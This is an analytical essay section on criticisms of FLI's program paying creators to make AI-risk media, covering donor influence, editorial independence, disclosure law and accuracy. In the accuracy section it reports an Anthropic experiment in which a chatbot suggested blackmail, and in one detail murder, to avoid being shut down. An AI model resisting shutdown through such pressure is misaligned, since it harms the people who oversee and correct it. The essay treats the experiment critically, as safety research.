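The critics quoted below were attacking the donors behind AI safety, FLI's other activities, or groups such as ControlAI that also pay creators. None was writing about the accelerator, but some of their arguments apply to it too.

### Manufactured opinion

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising President Trump on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". "Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for people who warn that AI could cause human extinction. Sacks argued that donors in the effective altruism movement had funded a successful publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. He cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine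 dislike*).

Sacks also relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who maps the organisations that warn about AI. She lists hundreds of them and traces much of their money to a few donors, who by her count had spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI. She concludes that the movement is "top down", not grassroots. The charge applies to FLI too, because one of the donors she names is Vitalik Buterin, the source of its endowment. But she calls Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, by far the largest donor.

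Weiss-Blatt's most direct criticism of FLI concerns a different grant. According to *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026), FLI gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups worried about existential risk. The center's co-founder, Tristan Harris, appears in the documentary *The AI Doc* as a moderate between the pessimists and the enthusiasts. Weiss-Blatt objects that an organisation funded by FLI is not neutral. The grant's wording supports her broader case, since it describes paying groups to make their messages more alike.

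The totals cited by critics keep growing. By October 2026 Weiss-Blatt's was nearly $3 billion, but it mixed past grants with projected ones. A report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, put the donors' spending at $5.9 billion and named FLI among the recipients. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, called the New York Post's article about that report deceptive. Coefficient Giving, which is central to the Bull Moose count, also funds global health and farm animal welfare, so its total spending is a poor measure of how much anyone has spent on warnings about AI. The accelerator's planned $1.2 million a year is about 0.04% of even the smaller total.

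The comparison with China is weak evidence that donors changed American opinion, because the two countries differ in far more than their AI safety donors. The same percentages appear in Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, which had Canada at 40% and the Netherlands at 36%. The polling also predates the accelerator's opening.

The public and the donors also worry about different things. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a newsletter on effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and lost jobs, not extinction. The Seismic Foundation's research also found extinction at the bottom of the public's list of worries. In an entry from her own newsletter, listed on Reletter's *AI PANIC* page, Weiss-Blatt reports a study of which AI risks would move the public to act, and says that years of "human extinction" messaging had failed to resonate. If she is right, that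 messaging can hardly explain why most Americans distrust AI.

This does not fully clear funders like FLI, which is also willing to pay for content about jobs. Paid content can strengthen a worry people already have, and that effect would be hard to separate from the effect of layoffs.

The AI industry also pays for persuasion. A staffer at the agency running Build American AI's influencer campaign said the goal was to subtly shift the public debate, according to Obsolete. Sacks himself has since launched an AI super PAC, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The industry's spending doesn't excuse FLI's, but when both sides are paying, it is harder to attribute public opinion to one side's money.

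### Editorial independence

A creator who takes money to cover AI risk may stop being a reliable judge of it. Critics have made this argument mainly about ControlAI, usually citing the SciShow episode it sponsored. The blog post *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (fromjason.xyz, 2025) argues that in this case "the video itself is the advertisement," whereas in an ordinary sponsorship a reviewer talks about iPads and then breaks off to sell a screen protector.

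He also noticed that the host, Hank Green, read out the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement almost word for word but left out "extinction". The video's description also left out the word, though the ControlAI page it linked to used it three times. The blogger suspects the aim was to worry viewers enough to click through without making them sceptical, though he admits Green may just have been embarrassed. The omission is ambiguous evidence of ControlAI's influence, because ControlAI's communications are supposed to be only about extinction risk, and a script it dictated would probably have kept the word.

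Other creators have described approaches from funders. Carl Brown, who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, said ControlAI had contacted him about collaborating. He looked into the group, disliked what he found, and said it felt like "a propaganda arm of the AI industry". On 5 September 2026, the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder published a video about offers of money. A summary of the video names the Center for AI Safety and ControlAI, but not FLI.

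The Dossier, a partisan critic of AI safety funding, extends the charge to journalism. In *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, it attacks Tarbell, which pays reporters' salaries for up to two years while they cover AI in newsrooms such as Bloomberg and The Guardian. On this view, paying for a beat shapes its coverage even if the funder never interferes with a story. This is a more plausible worry than dictated scripts, but a price per story can't show that the funder changed what the reporters wrote.

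Green gives the best reply of any creator who took the money. He still doubts that AI will kill everyone, so the sponsorship evidently did not buy his agreement. To show that his viewers hear several views, he pointed to unsponsored interviews with Senator Bernie Sanders, critics of AI company hype, and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence would wipe out humanity.

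But The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that those interviews were on Green's personal channel. Someone who watched only the SciShow episode heard about the sponsor's subject without hearing the range of views that Green cites in his defence. Green kept his own opinion, as his doubts show, but that doesn't mean the episode reflected it.

The accelerator has an advantage here over a co-written script like ControlAI's, because creators approach FLI with their own ideas. But the prospect of another grant may still influence them. A creator who hires an editor with FLI's money has a reason not to disappoint FLI next year. Support from several funders would reduce that pressure, but less so if the funders hold similar views, as Petr Lebedev's do.

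An FLI-funded video that argued against FLI's position would be the clearest sign of creators' independence. No such video is publicly known, but almost none of the funded projects are publicly known.

### Disclosure

Even a creator who keeps full control should tell the audience who is paying. But FLI's wording on disclosure, "in a manner appropriate for their platform", is loose enough that a creator might only add a line at the bottom of a video's description.

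The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, has a stricter standard for paid endorsements. FOMO Daily's *AI money is moving from the lab to the voter’s feed* summarises the rule as requiring creators and advertisers to disclose material connections "clearly and conspicuously". Under FTC guidance, influencers who endorse something in a video should put the disclosure in the video itself, not just in the text below it, so the line at the bottom of the description would not be enough.

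But the FTC's rules probably do not apply to most of the accelerator's grants. They cover messages that promote a product, service, brand, company or industry, and a video about loss of control normally promotes none of these. The FTC also mostly has authority over businesses, not charities such as FLI. Its rules can apply to a creator who earns a living from videos, but only if the video is commercial promotion. Lebedev's paid videos promoting BlueDot's courses come much closer to that than an explainer on AI benchmarks would.

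Federal election law is unlikely to fill the gap. Its disclaimer rules mainly cover candidates and political fundraising, so they would rarely apply to a video about AI risk that doesn't mention an election. As a result, a creator may have clearer legal duties when promoting a consumer product than when arguing for a ban on superintelligence.

YouTube's own rules go further. Creators must declare paid product placements, sponsorships and endorsements, and YouTube then tells viewers that the video includes paid promotion. Sponsorships include videos that an outside party has financed in whole or in part. A creator who used an FLI grant to make a particular video would therefore be wise to declare the grant. It is less clear what YouTube would expect when a grant pays for an editor or a camera that the creator uses for all their videos.

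TikTok does not allow paid political advertising, including payments to creators for branded political content, according to FOMO Daily. A daily AI news account, one of FLI's examples, might be allowed until it urged viewers to support a bill. If TikTok counts that as political advertising, disclosing the payment would not make it acceptable. The rule could also apply to the TikTok videos for which Build American AI's agencies were offering $5,000.

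FLI requires grantees to disclose its support specifically, which is better than the law's apparent minimum. FOMO Daily notes that creators can label a post as an ad without saying who paid for it, as two of Build American AI's creators did. FLI's requirement also covers newsletters and podcasts, where a platform may offer no label at all.

FLI could make the requirement much stronger by saying where the notice should go and publishing its list of grantees. Without the list, a viewer who sees no notice can't tell whether a creator broke the rule or never received a grant.

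### Accuracy and emphasis

A creator who discloses everything can still mislead viewers. Drew Spartz of AI Species made a video about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. There is no evidence that FLI paid for it.

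Spartz took the detail from deep in a paper and put it in the most visible place on the page because it sold better there. He has since turned to stories about how superhuman AI could take over, and says such storytelling evokes "the most primal caveman emotion". Any funder that judges creators by views or watch time gives them a reason to choose what to emphasize in the same way.

Weiss-Blatt thinks people were already retelling the blackmail experiment badly. In *The AI Doc*, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research says the model learned to blackmail "on its own". She replies that Anthropic's researchers had put the model under heavy pressure and tried hundreds of prompts before getting that result. The experiment can still be informative, since the purpose of a safety test is to find conditions that make a system fail, but viewers need to know that the researchers created those conditions.

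She makes a similar complaint about FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, who has repeatedly said that AI is less regulated than sandwich shops. Weiss-Blatt calls this false, because consumer protection, anti-discrimination, privacy and other laws already apply to AI. Tegmark's comparison is more defensible if it means only that US companies can release a model without a safety inspection. A grantee who repeated it without that explanation would misinform people.

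FLI's page sets no standard of accuracy for funded content. Even the Plz Don't Kill Us fellowship, which let its fellows post about almost anything, ruled out careless misinformation. FLI may check applicants' work privately, but its September 2026 priorities include worrying incidents and scenarios for losing control of AI, subjects where exaggeration is most tempting.

Some critics also blame alarming language for violence. Chris Lehane of OpenAI faulted "doomers" after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In December 2025 Weiss-Blatt wrote about a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI whose alleged threats had led OpenAI to lock down its San Francisco offices. But she described Stop AI as a loose group of volunteers without the large donors that back other organisations. Neither case involves a known FLI grantee.

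#### Is the warning itself exaggerated?

A more basic objection is that creators are spreading a claim most experts reject. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most experts say forecasts of imminent doom overestimate existing technology and underestimate the complexity of the real world, but it cited no survey for "most". This objection applies to paid AI-risk media in general.

The part about existing technology has become harder to defend since April 2026. By September, frontier AI had made "breathtaking leaps" within a year in autonomy, hacking and the ability to speed up AI research, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and had just joined its board, said he feared that AI could enter a rapid cycle of self-improvement.

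Two other researchers gave up jobs at leading companies. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned of systems that could soon "hack anything". Bilal Chughtai left Google DeepMind, where he had worked on safety, and then said that AI could kill everyone and that time to prevent it might be running out, according to Wright (2026), in *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns*.

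A few prominent warnings show that FLI's communications team did not invent the fear of AI. They do not show what most experts think, and people who fear AI are more likely to work on its safety in the first place. A creator can report the warnings and explain these limits.

Sponsored videos also vary more than the criticism suggests. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that some avoid the direst forecasts and cover how fast AI is improving or how existing systems misbehave. Lebedev's explainers on benchmarks and "cognitive offloading" fit that description. But the blackmail experiment also involved an existing system, so a less speculative subject does not guarantee accuracy.

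#### What gets crowded out?

Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but think extinction is the wrong thing to talk about. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of rogue AI attract press and investors, while the greater threat is the harm AI companies do to the environment. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed.

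This is a poor account of FLI's motives, because FLI takes no money from AI companies and wants to prohibit the product that several of them are trying to build. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, denied that safety advocates raise the alarm to help the labs, but saw a real risk that many advocates are "too cozy" with them.

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a nonprofit concerned with fairness and accountability, told The Washington Post that money going to the opposing camps has polarised the field. She said policymakers now treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist, just when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention.

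FLI can partly answer the objection about polarisation. Its head of communications, Ben Cumming, called AI the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing. The coalition is real, but its members don't all share FLI's most extreme fears, and it has not stopped the two sides from spending heavily against each other.

The best evidence on whether attention to extinction crowds out other concerns is about the public. In survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophic AI risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Hickok, however, is concerned about policymakers, who have limited time and can pass only so many laws. FLI could partly address this concern by funding more work on the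 concentration of power and on jobs, which were among the accelerator's original subjects, but neither its examples nor its new priorities include civil rights.
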